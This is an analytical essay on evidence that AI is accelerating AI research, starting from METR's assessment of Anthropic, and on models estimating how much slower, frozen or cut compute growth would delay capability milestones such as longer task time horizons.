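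METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives newer evidence, from a lab where AI was doing a growing share of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a small METR team, equivalent to two or three full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

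METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 figure could mean that earlier Anthropic scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

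METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

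Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the part of the assessment that bears most directly on a compute shortage.

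Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research is reached when AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed that threshold.

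### How much labour a doubling requires

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps what a doubling implies for researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress must more than double for the growth of effective compute to double. Cotra puts the required speed-up at two to three times.
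2. Software progress itself needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity is 1, research labour must grow by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as software improves, so holding the faster pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve caution, since software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's assessment. Todd also cites Greenblatt's much lower estimate at the time, a 1.6-fold rise in labour productivity, which would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15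 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's result surprised even people who follow the subject closely.

If METR is right, labour can replace a good deal of compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research output, which is barely enough for the low end of Cotra's range. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strong bottleneck that some economists expected. He does not rule out a limit that appears later, and says this was always the most plausible form of the bottleneck argument. Progress could also slow if training runs stopped growing, because some innovations depend on scale.

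But Anthropic was not short of chips while METR was there. Its spending on research compute in the first half of 2026 ran at almost five times the 2025 rate, if Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and the company's own accounts for 2026 cover the same costs. Part of that increase went to higher prices, and Davidson holds that compute growth did not accelerate. Tadepalli, whose analysis supplied Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute. METR's conclusion about training compute does not settle how much research compute contributed, because most research compute goes to other work.

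### Was it AI labour at all?

A rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change that OpenAI had already made. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the near-doubling of ECI growth in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed no sign of it. Anthropic's ECI growth then doubled in late 2025. On this account, each lab sped up once, at different times, rather than the frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace.

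Observers usually attribute OpenAI's speed-up to large-scale reinforcement learning, since the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much with research. nostalgebraist sees no reason to think Anthropic's similar speed-up had a different cause. That explanation is consistent with METR's lower figure of 1.4 when the comparison includes every developer, because a lab that is catching up will accelerate more than the industry does. It is also consistent with METR's view that causes other than AI assistance explain much of the progress in late 2025.

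Anthropic's Sonnet models had improved at nearly constant pretraining loss, which weakens the objection because it means the company was gaining a lot from later stages of training well before October 2025. Anthropic could still have scaled up reinforcement learning more slowly than OpenAI did. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so nostalgebraist's question has no public answer.

The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. Todd had earlier suggested that an unusually large training run might explain Mythos's lead. Such a jump would not recur every few months, leaving less lasting acceleration for AI labour to explain.

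OpenAI's records give another reason to doubt that researchers can make up for missing compute. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) interprets OpenAI's November report as showing that researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. A shortage of chips for experiments could explain this pattern, but so could a shift to fewer, larger experiments. In September, OpenAI had warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures.

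The effect of a compute shock depends partly on why Anthropic's pace doubled. If agents doubled it by doing work that researchers used to do, a lab with slower chip growth could still get much of the benefit. If the cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, a shortage would make the gain harder to repeat, because that method uses a great deal of compute.

### AI researchers need chips too

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to run, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference compute as a possible bottleneck alongside experiment compute. A cut in a lab's research compute reduces both the compute that runs its AI researchers and the compute available for their experiments.

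With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, the harm from losing compute depends on how much of the labour comes from AI. The table shows the case where the lab halves both its AI agents and its experiments.

| Share of research labour done by AI | Pace of software progress after the cut |
|---|---|
| None | 73% of the old pace |
| Half | 62% |
| Nine tenths | 53% |
| All | 50% |

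If AI had raised research labour tenfold, as Cotra guesses, nine tenths of it would come from agents. Software progress at such a lab would slow by nearly half, compared with about a quarter at a lab that relied on people. In the last row, the elasticity no longer matters because both inputs fall by half, so neither can make up for the other.

The lab could give agents a larger share of the remaining chips, but it would run even fewer experiments. Renting more chips would be expensive, since every lab would want them for the same purpose. Todd estimated that an H100, which then rented for about $2 an hour, could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If those workers became nearly as useful as office staff paid $50 an hour, buyers would bid the rent much higher.

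During a compute freeze, better software would still let a lab run more AI agents on the same chips. If its methods improved threefold a year, it could triple its AI labour without new chips. The number of near-frontier experiments would not grow in the same way, because better software also lets the lab train a stronger frontier model with the same compute, and testing ideas on that model takes as many chips as before. After a year or two of frozen compute, the lab could therefore have plenty of AI researchers but too few experiments for them to run.

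### A feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips

Better software makes AI labour cheaper and more capable, and more AI labour produces better software. If this loop were strong enough, progress would speed up even with no new chips. Researchers call this a software-only intelligence explosion.

Software adds to AI labour by letting each chip do more research work and by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects separately. Research tasks are complements, so the ones left to humans hold back the rest until AI can do them too.

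Whitfill and Wu start from the point where AI can do everything a human researcher does, and they hold the number of chips fixed. How the loop behaves then depends on two exponents in the ideas-production law: λ, which measures the effect of extra research input, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Progress keeps accelerating if |
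|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could already have set off an intelligence explosion if β were negative. So if labour and compute are complements, the feedback loop almost certainly fades.

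If research input has been tripling each year, threefold annual software progress makes λ equal to β, so even the easiest condition is borderline. Sixfold progress makes λ/β about 1.6, which is enough if the elasticity is above 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1 and Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, the ratio must exceed 1.8, which would take more than sevenfold progress a year. Whether a loop could sustain itself therefore depends partly on how fast methods improve, which is disputed.

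The next table uses the earlier example, with milestones three and six years away. It assumes that compute freezes permanently, software efficiency initially triples each year, and each doubling of that efficiency changes the pace of further progress.

| Change in pace with each doubling | First milestone arrives after | Second milestone arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 7% slower | 10.1 years | 31 years |
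| No change | 6.8 years | 13.6 years |
| 7% faster | 4.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 15% faster | 3.5 years | 4.3 years |

In the last row, the second milestone arrives earlier than on the original trend, even though the lab gets no more chips. A shock would still delay progress, because the same loop would run faster with more chips. If compute kept growing fourfold a year, and each quadrupling doubled the pace of software progress, the two milestones would arrive after about 1.6 and 2.0 years. The freeze therefore delays them by 1.9 and 2.4 years, compared with 3.8 and 7.6 years when there is no loop and methods improve threefold a year.

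Even a feedback loop that fades could offset part of a freeze. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, without lasting acceleration. In the example, software would have to improve about 2.3 times as fast as before to replace all the growth that had come from chips. The speedup might not continue without new chips, because Davidson still considers compute bottlenecks plausible.

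The timing of the shock matters as much as the strength of the loop. METR's report persuaded Davidson that full automation is closer than he had thought, but labs have not reached it. If chips became scarce before then, labs could run fewer experiments and agents to automate research, and the loop would start later. If the shock came after full automation, software progress would already be much faster, so the same shortage would delay progress by fewer months.

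## How long would milestones be delayed if compute grew more slowly?

The most direct way to estimate the delay from a compute slowdown leaves out AI researchers' contribution to progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that better methods come only from experiments, and concludes that time horizons grow in proportion to a lab's research compute. If compute doubles half as often, time horizons also double half as often. This would happen, for example, if a lab's compute had been quadrupling every year and began only doubling.

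### Why horizons would follow compute

Two trends that held steady until 2025 support the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and put it at around 110 minutes for the best models then, such as OpenAI's o3. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data to estimate that the company's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate, though they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what they cost.

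The derivation connects the two trends in four steps. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute and A is software efficiency.

1. A model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, so Y = F(A × C). F can be any smooth function.
2. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A), where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
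3. Software efficiency follows the ideas-production law, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, with experiment compute as the only research input. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
4. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. This gives

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

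Both growth rates in this equation had been constant, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. F must then be a power law, in which each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the power law continues to hold, γ × (1 + λ/β) stays fixed, and horizon growth speeds up and slows down with compute growth.

Step 3, in which software progress slows in proportion to compute growth, accounts for nearly half of the slowdown in horizon growth. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year but methods kept improving threefold a year, horizons would grow at 72% of their old pace (log 6 / log 12). In the proportional model they grow at 50%, because software progress halves as well.

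### Testing the power law

Some developers release the same model in several sizes, which lets researchers vary compute while methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose sizes together span about four orders of magnitude of training compute. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and Llama's by running METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

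Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to all 30 data points, allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. That slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so the larger ones had too little text to make full use of their compute. When they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, the R² rose to 0.949.

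The slope γ is estimated at about 0.45, so doubling training compute without changing the methods lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Ho and Whitfill separately estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. The multiplier is therefore 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9, so horizons should grow slightly more slowly than research compute. That is close to what happened at OpenAI. The slope also implies software progress of about 3.5-fold a year, near the older threefold estimate, but the 95% range runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

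Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers two model families and the points still bend slightly downwards. The test also addresses only the link between effective compute and the horizon. A slowdown forecast depends at least as much on whether software progress slows when growth in experiment compute slows, and the test provides no evidence that it does.

### What OpenAI's 2025 plans implied

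Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that operations per dollar would keep increasing at the 2018–2025 rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

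With slower compute growth, the model projects that AI would complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the old trend suggests. The delay for the same tasks at 80% reliability would be seven years. One-week tasks at 50% reliability would be delayed by only two years. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative.

### A formula for the delay

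Suppose a milestone is T years away on the old trend, and after s years the pace of progress falls to a fraction f of what it was. The remaining T − s years of progress then take (T − s)/f years, so

delay = (T − s) × (1/f − 1)

If a milestone is four years away and compute growth halves after one year, the remaining three years of progress take six years. The milestone then arrives after seven years, three years late. The table applies the formula to other cases, with the slowdown always starting after one year.

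| Milestone's distance on the old trend | Delay if the pace falls to a half | To a third | To a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 years | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 8 years | 7 years | 14 years | 28 years |

Harder milestones slip more because more of the journey towards them falls after the slowdown. Demanding higher reliability has the same effect as demanding longer tasks. In METR (2026), a note on how modelling assumptions affect its results, the horizon at success rate p is

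h × (1/p − 1)^(1/k)

where h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, or two doublings behind. With doublings every seven months, models would reach any task length at 80% reliability 14 months after reaching it at 50%. At a third of the old pace the wait would be 42 months, which adds 28 months to the delay. Whitfill and colleagues' own figures for one-month tasks differ by about three years, so k was probably below 1 or their slowdown was deeper.

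Flat spending would delay milestones much more than halved growth. If a lab that rents its chips stopped increasing its compute bill, and the same money bought 30% more computing each year, its compute would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. Since log 1.3 / log 4 is 0.19, progress in the model would slow to about a fifth of its former pace. If spending flattened after one year, the milestone four years off would slip by nearly 13 years. A company that buys its chips would slow down later, because constant purchases would keep adding to its stock for several years.

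Compute growth would more likely slow gradually over several years than drop all at once. In the model, a year of threefold compute growth equals 0.79 years of progress on the old trend of fourfold annual growth. A year of twofold growth equals 0.5 years, and a year of 1.3-fold growth equals 0.19. A lab that went through all three in turn would make about a year and a half of old-trend progress in three years. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web app that does this conversion for any compute path a user enters, in dollars or in operations.

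### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case in which researchers contribute to software progress. They gave labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, and assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this case, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is small despite the large weight on labour because staff numbers had been growing much more slowly than compute. Labour had therefore contributed little to past progress, and it would contribute equally little after a slowdown. The result would be different if AI agents made research labour grow much faster. With the same weights, if compute grows fourfold a year and labour tenfold, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by only 28%. But agents need chips too, so their labour could not keep growing tenfold a year for long while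 compute grew slowly.

Diminishing returns, by contrast, would lengthen the delay. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve that lets γ fall as compute rises, which improved the R² to 0.972. With this curve, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two. Each doubling of compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, so a lab needs more doublings to reach the milestone and has to make the extra ones after growth has slowed.

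The seven-year figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a slight bend in two model families to much larger training runs, and part of that bend may reflect how Meta and Alibaba built the larger sizes. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

### How soon would methods slow down?

The proportional model also assumes that software progress drops to its new rate as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by arguing that compute is growing so fast that the adjustment has a half-life of months, and they expect that half-life to be only slightly longer during a slowdown.

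Under the ideas-production law, the half-life is log 2 / (λ × growth rate of experiment compute), using natural logarithms throughout, so it lengthens as growth slows. Threefold software progress a year on fourfold compute growth implies that λ/β is 0.79. If β is 1, the half-life is about eight months when compute grows fourfold a year, 15 months when it grows twofold and more than three years when it grows 1.3-fold. Assuming a fixed half-life is therefore reasonable for a mild slowdown but poor for flat spending.

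Progress in methods would slow only gradually, because the lab would still have its large experiment budget and would run out of easy ideas only as it used them. The table uses the earlier example of an industry whose milestones are three and six years away, and changes its compute growth starting today.

| Compute growth from now on | Methods improve threefold regardless | Methods slow gradually | Methods slow at once |
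|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 4.2 and 8.3 years | 5.5 and 11.4 years | 6.0 and 12.0 years |
| 1.3-fold a year | 5.5 and 11.0 years | 12.4 and 28.2 years | 15.9 and 31.7 years |

The right-hand column shows the proportional model. Allowing a gradual adjustment brings the milestones forward by about half a year in the mild case and by more than three years with flat spending. The choice between the first column and the other two matters far more. That choice depends on how much software progress needs growing experiment compute, which nobody has tested at a lab short of chips.

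Labs could also hide a slowdown for a while by shifting research compute from experiments to final training runs, whereas the model assumes constant shares. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its research compute on final runs. Its research compute now doubles each year instead of quadrupling, but it keeps quadrupling the compute for final runs by giving experiments a smaller share. By the formula in step 2, its horizon would grow at 74% of the old pace in the first year and 69% in the second, compared with 50% if the shares stayed constant. By the third year, final runs would take 80% of the lab's research compute, and the compute for experiments would be shrinking. The lab would then face a sharper slowdown than one that had kept its shares constant.

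### What the newest measurements do to the forecast

Time horizons have grown much faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues started from. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the model and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

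Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If horizons had doubled every seven months from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, they would have reached a 40-hour week around the end of 2027. The slowdown forecast put that milestone about two years later.

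The acceleration is a problem for the proportional model that better inputs would not fix. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If the old, nearly one-for-one ratio between horizon growth and compute growth had held, research compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it grew about fourfold at the leading labs. The multiplier that the model treats as fixed has therefore risen by around two thirds.

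METR credits AI assistance with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, but the proportional model rules out this feedback by assuming that labour never limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model holds only until such a feedback loop takes over. Davidson thinks part of the recent acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, as when labs began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. The ideas-production law also excludes this, because it assumes that ideas get steadily harder to find.

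The way METR measures time horizons probably does not explain why their growth sped up. Fithian showed that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so growth should instead have slowed once models passed that range.

The delay formula doesn't use the multiplier, so it can still give a rough answer from today's starting point. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is about two doublings from a 40-hour week. The table assumes that the 50% horizon was one week in early December 2026, that the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, and that any slowdown takes full effect immediately.

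| Milestone | Doublings continue every 3.6 months | Compute growth halves | Compute spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2033 |

Halving compute growth now would delay AI's ability to complete one-month tasks by about seven months at 50% reliability and 15 months at 80%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated delays of four and seven years. They assumed a deeper slowdown, but their estimates were longer mainly because the milestone was much further away, which left more doublings in task length to make at the slower pace. Flat spending would still delay the milestone by more than five years at 80% reliability, although a gradual adjustment of methods would shorten that delay.

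OpenAI's spending plans have changed too, and now imply a slowdown close to the halved case. If the company spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and increases spending at a constant rate to reach its planned cumulative total of $856 billion by 2030, spending grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute grows 2.1-fold annually, which in the model gives 55% of the pace under fourfold growth. This assumes that research keeps a constant share of compute, and the two spending figures may not cover quite the same things.

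If progress slows, errors in measuring today's models translate into longer errors in the timeline. METR's human timings may be off by a factor of 2.3, which amounts to about four months of progress at the current pace but nearly two years with flat spending. According to ErnestScribbler, counting the human experts' failed attempts would raise measured horizons by 28–47%, so models may be slightly closer to each milestone than the published figures suggest.

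The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is far larger. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from ECI scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are uncertain because the comparison converts between scales and the companies' tasks differ from METR's.

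Models' time horizons on real work would have to double about five times to close the 33-fold gap with their current horizons on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a year and a half. It would take three years if compute growth halved, and about eight if spending stayed flat. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. A milestone defined by useful work is therefore further away than the same task length on METR's chart, and a compute slowdown would delay it more.

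## What if compute were frozen or cut?

The proportional model of Whitfill and colleagues breaks down when compute stops growing. It ties the growth of time horizons to the growth of research compute, so it implies that progress eventually stops under a permanent freeze and that horizons shrink after a cut. But a lab that loses chips keeps the AI systems it has already trained, so its best system can't get worse.

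In *Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, estimates that cutting a lab's research compute tenfold would make progress about six times slower than if its compute stayed frozen at the old level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Two milestones that would be a year apart with frozen compute would be about six years apart after the cut.

The estimate is for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does much of the research. It assumes that the lab cuts experiments, research agents and final training runs by the same proportion.

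### Why the usual formula fails for a cut

Forecasting models usually multiply all the compute a lab has used for training by its current software efficiency. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier models that do this, and the AI Futures Model has the same structure. The formula works well while compute grows quickly, because most of the total is then recent, but it gives strange results after a cut, however a forecaster applies it.

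A forecaster who models a compute cut by dividing total training compute by ten overstates the harm, because effective compute then falls tenfold overnight, as though the lab had lost its best model and had to train it again. Leaving the total alone and slowing its growth understates the harm, because every later improvement in methods also raises the value of all the old training.

Suppose a lab has used 100 units of compute on training with a software efficiency of 1. It loses most of its chips, its efficiency doubles, and it then uses another 10 units. The lab used the first 100 units with the old methods, so if only the new units benefit from the better ones, its effective compute is 100 + 10 × 2 = 120. The usual formula applies the doubled efficiency to all 110 units and gives (100 + 10) × 2 = 220.

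The repair is to count training as a flow:

dQ/dt = T × A

Q is the effective compute in the lab's best model, T is the training compute the lab uses per year, and A is its software efficiency. A better method raises A, so each later operation contributes more effective compute, but the contribution of past operations does not change. A cut in compute reduces T, so Q grows more slowly but does not fall.

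The two approaches give different delays when compute stays low, but the same final delay when compute is cut and quickly returns to its old growth rate, because new training soon outweighs the old. For example, if compute falls tenfold and then grows fourfold a year, while methods improve threefold a year throughout, every later milestone is delayed by about 11 months.

### What happens after a tenfold cut

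The pace of progress is Q's yearly growth rate, T × A / Q. When T falls tenfold, the pace immediately falls tenfold. A lab whose effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year would then grow it by about 28% a year.

Software progress falls by less than compute does. If λ, the exponent that measures how much extra research input helps, is 0.6, a tenfold cut in compute initially slows the search for better methods fourfold (10^0.6). Better methods then make up some of the lost ground, but the lab needs more of them than it would have with its old chips, and they get harder to find. The lasting slowdown is therefore between fourfold and tenfold.

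The table applies the flow model to the earlier example, in which compute grew fourfold and methods improved threefold each year. It sets λ to 0.6 and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, to 1.

| Rise in effective compute | Old trend | Compute frozen | Compute cut tenfold, then frozen | Cut compared with freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 4 months | 2.9 years | 8.5 times as long |
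| Tenfold | 11 months | 1.8 years | 13 years | 7.2 times as long |
| Hundredfold | 1.9 years | 7.7 years | 50 years | 6.6 times as long |

The times in years are too long to take literally, because the example adds no researchers and assumes that AI agents don't speed up the work. The last column is more informative, starting near ten and falling toward a limit of 6.3.

### Deriving the lasting slowdown

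Let c be the size of the cut and N the lasting slowdown. The derivation compares a lab whose compute was cut with a lab whose compute was frozen, when each reaches effective compute Q.

1. With T constant, the pace of progress settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of software efficiency. N is therefore the ratio of the two labs' software growth rates.
2. By the ideas-production law, software efficiency grows in proportion to E^λ / A^β, where E is research input. The cut lab has c times less input, which slows it by c^λ. If it also needs m times better software to reach the same Q, further improvements are harder to find, which slows it by m^β. So N = c^λ × m^β.
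3. Since the pace is T × A / Q, software efficiency equals pace × Q / T. The cut lab's pace is N times lower and its training compute c times lower, so m = c / N.
4. Putting this into step 2 gives N = c^λ × (c / N)^β. Solving for N gives

N = c^((λ+β)/(1+β))

With c = 10, λ = 0.6 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.8 and N is about 6.3. To reach the same capability, the lab whose compute is cut needs methods about 1.6 times as good as those of the lab whose compute is frozen.

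A simpler calculation gives the same answer. When β is 1 and research input is constant, software efficiency rises by the same amount each year, so in the long run effective compute grows with the square of time. The cut reduces training compute by a factor of 10 and software gains by a factor of 4, so effective compute grows 40 times more slowly and takes √40, or about 6.3, times as long to reach the same level.

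The extreme cases also make sense. If β is very large, methods hardly improve, nearly all progress comes from training operations, and the slowdown approaches tenfold. If β is close to zero, the need for better methods adds almost no further slowdown, and progress slows about fourfold, in line with the drop in research output. If λ is 1, research slows as much as training does, and N is 10 for any β. Even if λ were zero, so that research needed no compute, a lab with β at 1 would progress 3.2 times more slowly, because it would still have to make up for its smaller training runs.

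### How firm is sixfold?

The formula is fairly sensitive to both exponents.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| λ = 0.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| λ = 0.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Fast progress suggests that ideas are getting harder to find only slowly, which means a low β. If research input has grown fourfold a year and λ is 0.6, then a threefold annual improvement in methods implies a β of about 0.76 and a slowdown of 5.9. A tenfold improvement implies a β of 0.36 and a slowdown of 5.1. In this simplified formula, λ matters at least as much as the rate of software progress. The group estimated λ by polling AI researchers, which is weak evidence, and no lab has published a measurement of it.

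λ should also rise as AI agents take over research, because a cut then removes researchers as well as experiments. Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 on compute gives a 5.3-fold slowdown for a lab that relies on people. If agents did all the work and ten of them achieved ten times as much as one, λ would be 1 and the lab would slow tenfold. Agents working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so the real slowdown would be smaller. The group's simulations fit this pattern, with a median slowdown of about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a lab's coding, and between 5.2-fold and 6-fold at later levels of capability.

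A simpler model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying international limits on AI, gives a much smaller slowdown. It makes the pace of progress proportional to the square root of research compute, so a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of about 3.2. The model has no separate term for training compute, so it leaves out the added slowdown from having to reach the same capability with smaller training runs. That omission accounts for much of the difference between its estimate and the AI Futures Project's.

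However, the flow model may exaggerate the penalty. It assumes that new methods never make old training more valuable, but later stages of training have greatly raised models' scores while pretraining loss stayed nearly constant. A lab that lost most of its chips could keep improving its best base model this way for some time, so the sixfold estimate is probably a little high for the first year or two.

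### What a freeze alone would do

In a forum discussion, a forecaster posted a separate estimate for a freeze without a cut, using the AI Futures Model with growth in experiment and training compute ending at the start of 2027. In the model, the freeze delayed the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The wait from 2027 grew from three years to 12, so progress was about four times slower.

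The forecaster reasoned that growth in training compute supplies roughly half of progress, and that a freeze removes that half. The other half comes from software, which also slows. The forecaster assumed that ten times more experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold (a λ of 0.4), and attributed about 70% of the growth in research effort to experiment compute. Without growth in experiment compute, software progress eventually falls to about 30% of the rate it would have had. The fall is gradual, so the average over the 12 years is nearer 50%, which leaves overall progress at about a quarter of its old pace.

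How much a freeze slows progress depends heavily on when it starts. When the forecaster stopped compute growth at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrived after about 2.2 years rather than 1.2, less than twice as long. A lab that has already built up its compute misses less growth before the milestone. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project moved one forecaster's median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. If that date is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would probably slow the approach to it by less than fourfold.

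AI agents could weaken the effect of a freeze if they improved software fast enough to sustain their own progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that, with compute fixed, this requires each extra point on the ECI to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Its rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%, which implies that progress under a freeze would gradually slow. The paper also finds that the gain per point has been rising, so a freeze several years from now might have a milder effect.

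### Why the two factors do not multiply

The fourfold figure for the freeze and the sixfold figure for the cut cannot be multiplied to show that a tenfold cut would make progress 24 times slower than the old trend, because they do not describe the same stretch of progress from the same starting date. The fourfold figure covers the approach to the Automated Coder from 2027, while the sixfold figure is a lasting ratio for a period when AI is already doing much of the research.

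The two slowdown factors also change in opposite directions as the milestone gets further away. In the flow-model table, a freeze doubles the time needed for a tenfold gain in effective compute and quadruples it for a hundredfold gain, while the further slowdown from the cut shrinks from a factor of 7.2 to 6.6. To get the total effect, a forecaster has to run one model from the date of the shock to the milestone.

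### Two years without new chips

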